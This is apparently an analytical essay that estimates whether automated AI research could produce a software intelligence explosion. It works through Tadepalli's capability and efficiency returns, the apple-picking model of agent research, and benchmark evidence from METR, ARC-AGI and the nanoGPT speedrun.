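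The missing long tasks probably explain part of this. A sample that stops at 18.5 hours makes long tasks look rarer than they are, which raises the index, especially when the fit starts close to the cut-off. Tadepalli's index of 1.74 for tasks above four hours, which counts every task equally, suggests the same thing. In an exact Pareto tail, weighting tasks by their length lowers the index by one, so the weighted index should have been 0.74, not 1.31. At 0.74, each doubling of the horizon removes 40% of the remaining human work instead of 60%.

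Tadepalli checks the baseline against two other datasets. A METR study of 246 real issues in open-source software gives 1.87, but METR asked the developers to submit issues that would take at most two hours, so this sample has even fewer long tasks. GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, gives 1.34. This is close to the baseline, but it counts tasks equally, and Tadepalli warns that it isn't directly comparable. Subtracting one to adjust for this gives 0.34. GDPval includes tasks of up to 605 hours, so a cut-off in task length affects it less, but most of its work has little to do with AI research.

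### How much of the growth came from software

Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without more hardware. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, using *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The calculation treats growth in the horizon as proportional to growth in effective training compute. The physical compute used to train leading models has grown 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have had the same effect as a further 3.6-fold increase a year. The natural logarithms of these figures are 1.50 and 1.27, so algorithms account for 1.27 out of 2.77, or 46%.

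Given the uncertainty about algorithmic progress, software's share of the growth could be anywhere from 31% to 71%. Two other ways of dividing up the growth give 40% and 52%. With the software part alone, the share of research tasks that only humans can do would fall by about 69% a year instead of 92%.

The 46% figure could be too high for a world with fixed hardware, because some of the software progress may have depended on growing hardware. The same caveat applies to the historical estimates of returns to research.

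### How well other tasks can make up for a scarce one

Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution, and two models of AI-driven growth that use 0.5 and 0.67. All these values are based on studies of how easily machinery replaces labour in the whole economy.

The nearest evidence from AI companies comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If compute and staff are good substitutes, companies should have bought much more compute per employee in response. If they are complements, that ratio should have changed little.

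Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour is 2.58. This means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6% more research compute per employee, so compute and labour are strong substitutes.

The other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

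The same spending data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the input is compute or large experiments. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

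Neither estimate is quite the elasticity that Tadepalli needs, because both compare staff with experiment compute, and Tadepalli's model is about human and AI labour. Tadepalli uses the result near zero as a reason to let the elasticity go as low as zero. (Above one, the capability condition holds automatically.)

A low elasticity also makes an explosion harder in Whitfill and Wu's model than in Tadepalli's. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI labour can never replace experiments, so if the elasticity is below one and hardware is fixed, progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which they consider implausible. In Tadepalli's model, AI gradually takes over the scarce human tasks, so an explosion remains possible even if the elasticity is zero.

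### The capability returns

The capability returns combine all of these numbers:

$$r_C = \frac{k\, s\, g_h}{(1-\sigma)\, g_R}$$

Here $s$ is the software share, $g_h$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, both in natural logarithms per year. Tadepalli estimates $g_R$ from staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 0.86 in logarithms. The numerator is about 1.16 and the denominator about 0.34, so the capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of 2.5, when a factor of 1.3 would be enough.

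To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on the published evidence. The 95% interval for the capability returns runs from 0.60 to 8.22, and the returns are above one in 85% of the draws. The median is 2.01, which is below the baseline because the ranges for the tail index and the elasticity extend further below their baselines than above them. The median seems a better summary than the baseline, because many of the problems with the tail index suggest that its baseline value is too high.

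The next table shows what happens when one or two inputs change and the others stay at the baseline.

| Change from the baseline | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days | 2.3 |
| Software share of 31% | 2.3 |
| Tail index of 0.74 | 2.0 |
| Tail index of 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Tail index of 0.34 | 0.9 |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Elasticity of zero | 1.35 |
| Tail index of 0.52 and elasticity of 0.3 | 0.8 |
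| Tail index of 0.52 and elasticity of zero | 0.5 |

Within Tadepalli's ranges, no single change brings the returns below one, but a low tail index and a low elasticity together do. With a tail index of 0.52, any elasticity below about 0.47 is low enough, including the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. So capability progress has probably been fast enough for an explosion, but with much less room for error than one would think from the 3.45 figure.

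### Whether task length is the right scale

The conversion assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, but in METR's results success declines much more gradually with task length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

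This also affects the growth rate. The slope of the success curve, $b$, determines how quickly failures on short tasks become rarer as the horizon gets longer, and it is lower than Tadepalli's tail index. If people have to do whatever AI fails at, each doubling of the horizon eventually removes about 45% of the remaining human work, and the capability returns fall to about 2.3. A company could avoid some of this drop by letting the AI try again, as long as it has an easy way to tell whether an attempt worked.

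METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and need little background knowledge. METR rated them on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average task has about three of these features, and none has more than eight. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length but improve at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones.

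METR also tested models on real tasks from its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models performed about as well as would be expected from the contractors' times. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of a maintainer's work.

Tadepalli's formula implies that Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, could do about 82% of the work in a company whose tasks had the same lengths as METR's. OpenAI's internal figures are much lower. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

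The agents' horizon is therefore far below what METR's tests suggest, but it is not obviously growing more slowly. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, which suggests that their horizon more than doubled in seven months. At 131 days per doubling, it would have tripled. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same company's data to show that the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Both findings could be right if agents are learning to do more long tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Slow growth at 80% would be a problem for Tadepalli's conversion, which relies on Kwa and colleagues' finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate.

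The most serious objection is that a necessary ability may have little to do with task length. An experienced researcher can sometimes tell within minutes that a research direction is a dead end, so on METR's scale this would be a short task that AI should have mastered long ago. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code for running finished models, so the kind of work matters as well as its length. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability, a task that depends on judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

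Suppose that 5% of research time, spread over tasks of every length, needs an ability that AI lacks. At a 32-hour horizon, the human-only share would be about 10%, compared with 5% if AI had that ability. The next doubling of the horizon would remove only 29% of the human-only share, and later doublings would remove less and less. The time horizon could then keep doubling every four months while the human-only share hardly changed, until AI acquired the missing ability.

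## How fast AI gets cheaper at a given task, and which rate is the limit

A company gains little from an AI ability that costs more to use than a human researcher, so Tadepalli's other condition concerns efficiency. The simplest way to measure efficiency is to fix a level of performance, such as 60% on a test, and track how much inference compute a model needs to reach it.

Better work on the same task also counts as efficiency, even above human level. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would therefore count only as more efficient at that task. Measurements at a fixed score miss such gains, and Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

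### How much of the fall in prices comes from software

AI companies rarely publish how much computation their models use, so researchers usually infer it from prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, took the cheapest available token prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the cost of running the whole test. Their largest sample has 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then fitted this equation:

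$$\log(\text{cost}) = b_0 + b_1 \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} + b_2 t$$

Here $Y$ is the model's score, $t$ is the date, and $b_2$ measures how fast the cost falls at a given score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year.

Prices also fall when sellers accept lower profits or when chips improve. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. Their cost fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by a 1.43-fold yearly improvement in hardware leaves 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. (If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, which is how Tadepalli describes the adjustment, the result is about 3.5.)

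The estimate depends heavily on keeping only the best-value models. When every open-weight model is included, the figure is 0.85, meaning the compute needed for a given score rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers build many models for purposes other than value, such as speed. A company automating its research would choose the best-value models, but keeping only those models in the data probably also makes the trend steeper. A model is kept only if it improves on earlier ones, and the first models in the data have few predecessors, so expensive ones stay in.

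*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier work in progress by the same four researchers, estimated the rate at 3 to 10 times a year. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, is the benchmark closest to AI research. It has only 13 usable data points, and after the hardware adjustment the interval runs from 0.48 to 22.5, so we can learn almost nothing from it.

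Raw prices have fallen much faster. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The Epoch AI estimates track the price per token, but newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. The estimates also rely on far fewer models and start earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

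Companies can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. They can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) or on much more data than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute about tenfold. If total hardware is fixed, the company has to take that training compute from something else. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress and do not correct for larger training budgets, so even 3.22 may be too high for a software intelligence explosion.

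The pace also varies with difficulty. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. These figures include closed models and improvements in hardware, but the difference still matters a lot because an AI company would presumably want its automated researchers to have recent and difficult abilities.

### From first success to cheap success

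ARC-AGI-1 is a good example of how quickly a new ability can become cheap. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

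| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By March 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |

The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the last two rows come from a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC Prize later recalculated the o3 costs using the list price of a related model, $80 per million tokens, so they are not what OpenAI spent.

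From o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the cost fell 390-fold within a year, from about $4,500, while the score rose slightly. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* presents this as a stark gain in efficiency, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* warns that it probably reflects fewer parallel attempts more than better algorithms. That seems right, because a $26 version of o3 came within 12 points of o3's top score at less than 1% of the cost. That version is a fairer starting point. Gemini 3 Flash Preview beat its score at about 1/150 of the cost, at most 15 months later.

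This is still far faster than 3.22-fold a year, and some of the difference may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) believes that new models are overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, meaning that their skill at these puzzles wouldn't fully carry over to unfamiliar ones. When it gave one version of Gemini 3 a prompt containing only grids of numbers, the model correctly referred to the colours that the numbers stand for in ARC puzzles.

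Costs have also fallen quickly without training aimed at the benchmark. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that uses a general-purpose open-weight model to solve 57.5% of the puzzles for $0.25 each. A system from 2024 solved 53.6% for about $29 each. The cost per puzzle fell 116-fold, or about 11-fold a year if it took two years, although the test conditions differed.

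The later versions of the test also began with high costs. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle, and GPT-5.5 later scored 85.0% at $1.87. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September 2026, at a total cost of about $26,000. With less reasoning before each move, it scored only 17.5% and the run cost more, about $38,000.

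ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. In little over a year, the cost of using AI fell from about five times that amount to about a thirtieth of it. If research abilities follow the same pattern, companies won't have a good reason to use AI for a task until some time after AI can first do it.

Tadepalli's model has no such delay, because AI is equally efficient at every task it can do in the model. Leaving out the delay could matter a good deal when a project needs all of the tasks. Suppose nine tasks each take one unit of compute, and AI has just learned a tenth that takes 100. Completing all ten once takes 109 units, and the new task accounts for 92% of them. The AI workforce will then grow slowly until the new task takes less compute, even if the other nine come to need almost none.

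New abilities also tend to require models that cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are bigger and reason for longer. Old tasks can therefore become much cheaper even as a company with fixed hardware can run fewer copies of its best model.

### The efficiency returns

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

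$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}$$

Both rates are in natural logarithms per year. Tadepalli combines four estimates of $g_\nu$, giving half the weight to the inference-price estimate because it measures the right kind of efficiency, and a sixth to each of the others. Those three measure training efficiency, but they cover roughly a decade of progress and measure computation directly instead of inferring it from prices. The returns in the last column are each rate divided by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies.

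| Estimate | Weight | Yearly gain | Log growth rate | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, open-weight models | 1/2 | 3.22-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training compute, language models | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training compute, image recognition | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |

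Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed for progress to sustain itself. The 95% interval for the returns, measured as doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, is 0.45 to 2.52. If efficiency growth were just over 6% slower, the central estimate would fall below the threshold of one.

The average depends on the weights. If all four sources counted equally, the returns would be 0.92. Much of this comes from the low figure for gains that do not depend on scale. Leaving that figure out and keeping the other weights in proportion gives 1.26.

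*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 2.5-fold a year, which agrees well with the weighted average. However, this figure is also for training, and GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of returns are mostly higher. Their central estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision. Counting the papers in each field misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language model researchers took from computer vision.

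Ho and Whitfill also tried a calculation based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022, which is closer to Tadepalli's method. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year, staff at 0.85 and compute spending at 1.3. They give compute two thirds of the weight because they guess that it accounts for that share of research spending. Research effort then grew at about 1.15 a year, and the returns are 0.96. With the same growth in effort, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be 0.80.

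The returns fall much further if experiment compute stays fixed. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research effort, doubling the number of researchers raises that effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill point out that this divides all their estimates by three, which puts them all below one. The same correction to Tadepalli's figures, with effort growing at 1.15, gives returns of 0.27 for efficiency and 0.86 for capability. Neither kind of progress would then be fast enough, and the shortage of experiments would matter more than which of the two was slower.

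Other choices raise the estimates, such as counting researchers outside the leading companies, who also contribute ideas and whose numbers have grown more slowly. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, which would raise the efficiency returns to about 4.4. That is probably too high, because the leading companies surely account for more of the progress than their share of the sector's staff. Still, the choice of whose research to count can change whether the estimated returns exceed one.

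### Both conditions in one simulation

To see how often both conditions hold, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency growth usually fell between 0.42 and 2.02 a year, and research effort growth between 0.64 and 1.15. The other inputs, which determine the capability returns, varied over the ranges described in the previous section.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
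| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. An explosion needs both, so it seems more likely when only one is considered. The lower of the two returns has a median of 0.99, and it is the efficiency return in 80% of draws.

Tadepalli also calculated how much of the variation in whether an explosion occurs would disappear, on average, if we knew one input exactly. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of it. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%, and the rest depends on how efficiency growth combines with them. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The inputs that affect only the capability returns each account for 2%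 or less of the variation, because capability is seldom what prevents an explosion in these draws.

Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, not to express how likely each value is, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The result is close to half mainly because the central estimate of efficiency returns is close to one, and that estimate depends on the weights. The efficiency condition would hold in about 42% of draws with equal weights and in about 74% with inference prices alone.

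The simulation also relies on the model's assumptions. No draw includes a shortage of experiment compute or a task that AI can never learn, either of which could prevent an explosion. The draws also omit the full automation of research, which would remove the capability condition. Every input comes from a period when hardware was growing quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues get a less favourable answer using a different method. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In their calibration, progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups engineers report suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although the figure has been rising. Because it relies on these reports, the estimate is no more precise than Tadepalli's, but it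 is evidence of AI's actual effect on research.

### Whether efficiency really is the slower of the two

The efficiency return and the capability return are both calculated by dividing by research effort, so errors in measuring effort cannot change which is lower. That depends only on how fast efficiency and capability have grown. The efficiency return is estimated at 0.80 using experiment compute and 4.4 using the whole sector's staff, and the corresponding capability returns are about 2.6 and 14. At Tadepalli's central values, efficiency would have to improve about 20-fold a year for its return to match the capability return.

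The two growth rates come from different periods. The inference prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, the other efficiency estimates mostly cover the decade before 2023, and the time-horizon trend begins in 2023. Using recent data for both widens the gap. Inference prices alone give efficiency returns of 1.36, while the 89-day doubling time that METR found for the period since 2024 raises the capability returns from 3.45 to about 5.1.

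Relying on open-weight models doesn't seem to change the ranking either, at least on the available benchmarks. With closed models included, the hardware-adjusted gain is 3.7-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 8.2-fold on a test of competition mathematics. Both are well below 20-fold, even though they include the effect of shrinking profit margins. However, AI companies might use more efficient models internally than the ones they sell. Cunningham and colleagues list how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside these companies among the biggest unknowns.

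Companies now use more inference compute for research. If AI already does a significant share of that research, total research effort has grown faster than staff numbers, which lowers both returns equally. More inference spending also directly raises benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher running costs, although the effect was much smaller for software engineering. If higher inference spending also caused half the growth in time horizons, the capability returns would fall to about 1.7, still above 1.07.

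A company can also move inference compute from its customers to its own research. If research now gets 5% of the total, moving all the rest would make the AI research workforce 20 times larger, equivalent to more than three years of efficiency progress at 2.5-fold a year. This could make efficiency much less of a constraint for a while, but a company can only do it once. Nobody outside the companies knows how much more compute they could move, because they do not publish how much of their inference compute already goes to research.

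The ranking is less secure if capability has grown more slowly than in the central estimate. A tail index of 0.74 and an elasticity of 0.3, both reasonable values, lower the capability returns to 1.09, almost the same as the efficiency returns.

It could also reverse if efficiency grows much faster on difficult tasks. The price of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold per year, or about 22-fold after adjusting for hardware, which is slightly more than the 20-fold rate at which the two returns are equal. Costs on ARC-AGI-1 fell even faster. Lower profit margins and larger training budgets caused some of the decline, but no one has measured how much. If better software caused most of it, AI's newest abilities could become cheap so quickly that the arrival of the next ability would be the tighter limit.

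## Why gains may run out between one model generation and the next

In Tadepalli's model, research tasks never run out, so an AI that can do half of them does half of the work every month. But part of AI research is a search for improvements, such as a faster way to run a calculation or a better learning rate, and researchers can find each improvement only once. Once agents have found all the improvements they are able to find, they add nothing more, however cheap they are, until a stronger model replaces them.

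### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to a robot picking apples. It picks more cheaply than a person does, but it can only reach the lower branches. This equation gives the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet:

$$\text{share unfound} = q\,e^{-v_H x_H - v_A x_A} + (1-q)\,e^{-v_H x_H}$$

Here $q$ is the agents' reach, the share of improvements they can find at all. Spending on people and agents is $x_H$ and $x_A$, and $v_H$ and $v_A$ are the rates at which that spending yields new improvements. The first term covers the improvements within the agents' reach, which people also look for. The second covers those only people can find.

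Suppose the reach is 0.6, the agents' rate is 5 and the human rate is 1. The table shows how much remains unfound if a company spends its whole budget on either agents or humans.

| Budget | Unfound with agents alone | Unfound with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 90% |
| 0.36 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% |

Agents find far more than people at first, but people catch up at a budget of about 0.9, when agents have almost stopped finding anything new. Agents alone can find at most 60% of what there is to find, however much is spent on them. People alone would find the same share with a budget of 0.92.

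The best plan is to spend on agents first and then switch to people. The switch should come when another dollar buys the same progress either way, which is when spending on agents reaches

$$\frac{1}{v_A}\ln\!\left(\frac{q\,(v_A-v_H)}{(1-q)\,v_H}\right)$$

In the example, the switch comes at time 0.36, when 50% of the improvements are still unfound. Only a fifth of those are within the agents' reach, which exactly cancels their fivefold advantage in speed. If a new generation of agents has a reach of 0.8, it can find half of the improvements that previously only people could find, and the switch doesn't come until 25% are unfound.

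Making the old agents ten times cheaper does much less. With a rate of 50 and a reach of 0.6, this moves the switch only from 50% to 41%. The top row of Tadepalli's table also shows that greater efficiency barely helps if capability stays fixed, although the two models reach this result differently.

After the switch, human progress continues at its old proportional rate. Each generation of agents therefore produces a jump in progress but no lasting acceleration, whereas most models of AI-assisted research predict that better AI permanently raises the pace. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that as of March 2026, agents could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a professional would in about a week (they say a month elsewhere in the essay). A company could not get a second jump like this by running the same agents again.

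How far agents can improve a program also depends on the version they start from. If it is unoptimised, they should improve it quickly and then stall well short of the best human version, because people have also found improvements that agents can't. If they start from the human record instead, they have less to find but should end up ahead of it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) fits the first prediction. Its search with Claude 4.5 Opus cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, when the human record was under 2.1 minutes. A longer or better-designed search might have got further, though.

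### When each generation improves the next

Cunningham and Shetty also apply the model to AI research itself, where agents use the improvements they find to build their successors. Each generation finds every improvement within its reach. Once the total number of improvements found passes a minimum, the next generation's reach rises in proportion to that total.

Without human help, progress sustains itself only if each increase in the agents' reach uncovers enough improvements to make the next generation's increase larger. In terms of METR's time horizon, each doubling has to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. Suppose a new generation adds 0.10 to the agents' reach. If each increase is 80% as large as the last, the next two are 0.08 and 0.064, and the increases never total more than 0.5. If each is 120% as large, the next two are 0.12 and 0.144, and progress accelerates.

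Whether the condition holds depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current reach, and that number can change as the loop proceeds. If there are few improvements between the easy ones and the very hard ones, a loop that has been accelerating can stall at that gap. Tadepalli's model has no such gaps, because it assumes that each doubling of technology removes the same fraction of the human-only share. Cunningham and Shetty describe their dynamic model as a proof of concept and don't estimate where gaps might be.

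### The evidence up to March 2026

The nanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of which training improvements came from humans and which came from AI. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), was one of the deepest human contributions. It cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it for much larger models. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, and the other merged two operations on the chip.

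This comparison is rather unfair to the agents. Muon was the third record, when training still took half an hour and there was much more to gain. In July, METR (2026) calculated that the records since January 2025 had cut training time by 57%, or about 1.3% per record. The AI contributions were therefore about average for that period.

In April, METR (2026) sorted all 77 records by how original the idea was. The four records credited to AI systems, each with a human co-contributor, were all rated shallow or moderate. But so were most of the recent human records, and four cases are too few to show a difference. One of the AI systems also found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the program silently ignore a setting.

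Shallow ideas can also add up to large gains. METR attributes a 21-fold speed-up, out of 31-fold overall, to shallow and moderate contributions, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ones. An agent limited to shallow ideas could in principle have found most of the gains. However, many of the shallow gains came from adopting something difficult that other researchers had already built. One record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a new library for part of the model's calculations. Agents can keep making gains this way only if someone keeps building new things for them to adopt.

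In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on improving a training program for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he said they weren't groundbreaking research. They included adjusted constants and even a different random seed.

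Agents have sometimes beaten experts by larger margins. TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training a model while it works on a problem, made one calculation used in predicting protein structure over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the problem said its strategy was similar to the best humans' but better executed.

The other prediction, that agents start fast and fall behind, matches results from RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks that both people and agents attempted. Agents did better on short time budgets, but people gained more from extra time and overtook them on long ones. The table above shows the same pattern, though the agents tested in RE-Bench were much weaker than today's.

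### Whether agents now find deeper improvements

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports the most direct test of originality. The company, which trains AI models, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for two weeks on a version of the speedrun where the aim is to use the fewest training steps. Contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, and Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

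In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the other phases, the agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. We would expect this if the agents couldn't come up with original ideas, although the company calls its experiments a lower bound on what agents could do.

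In a July study, METR compared the cost of the agents' work with the cost of people's. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI judge's reading of the code. It then gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and API costs, starting from a record set in March.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People could have achieved these gains for roughly $2,500 and $3,750, respectively. The speedrun's maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the gains.

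The estimate of human costs is very uncertain. If a 1% gain actually costs $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8 remains the better buy up to a budget of about $14,400, rather than $3,300. METR's agents also ran experiments wastefully, and experiments made up most of the cost. The gains did not stop as abruptly as the apple-picking model predicts. For the newer models, each doubling of spending kept producing roughly similar gains into the thousands of dollars, which is still a steep form of diminishing returns.

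The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a set of 153 runs that did include them. The runs covered 18 models and used eight chips each. The next table gives some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The baseline needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600.

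| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |

Newer models get much further, as the apple-picking model predicts. Longer runs explain part of the difference, but Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by a wide margin in about the same time. Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 after a day, but it saved another 284 steps over the following week, which it could not have done if it had quickly run out of improvements it could find. I read this as evidence that the amount of progress agents can make before stalling is growing fast, and that the best models may work for more than a few days before they stall.

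No model matched the human record, so people had still found improvements that the agents hadn't. We also can't tell from the step counts whether Fable 5 had original ideas or was just much better at tuning and combining known ones. To find out, we would need to run the latest models on the test in which every idea has to be new.

Gains can also stall for reasons other than a missing ability. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes an agent that the video company HeyGen asked to speed up a video-decoding program. The agent cut the time from 14.47 seconds to 6.64 and then got stuck adjusting settings for tiny gains. HeyGen added a rule that after two gains of less than 1%, the agent should stop tuning and restructure the slowest part of the program. A few experiments later the agent made this larger change, which it had been capable of all along but hadn't tried, and cut the time to 4.82 seconds.

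Better instructions or scaffolding might therefore extend what agents find without a new model. The evidence on scaffolding is mixed. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on the speedrun for several days with different scaffolding, and the choice of scaffolding affected the final records little compared with the noise. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, however, they report that their own scaffolding raised the best score from 30% to 95.5%. Scaffolding may help less with finding new improvements than with keeping track of a long game, but two tasks are weak evidence for this.

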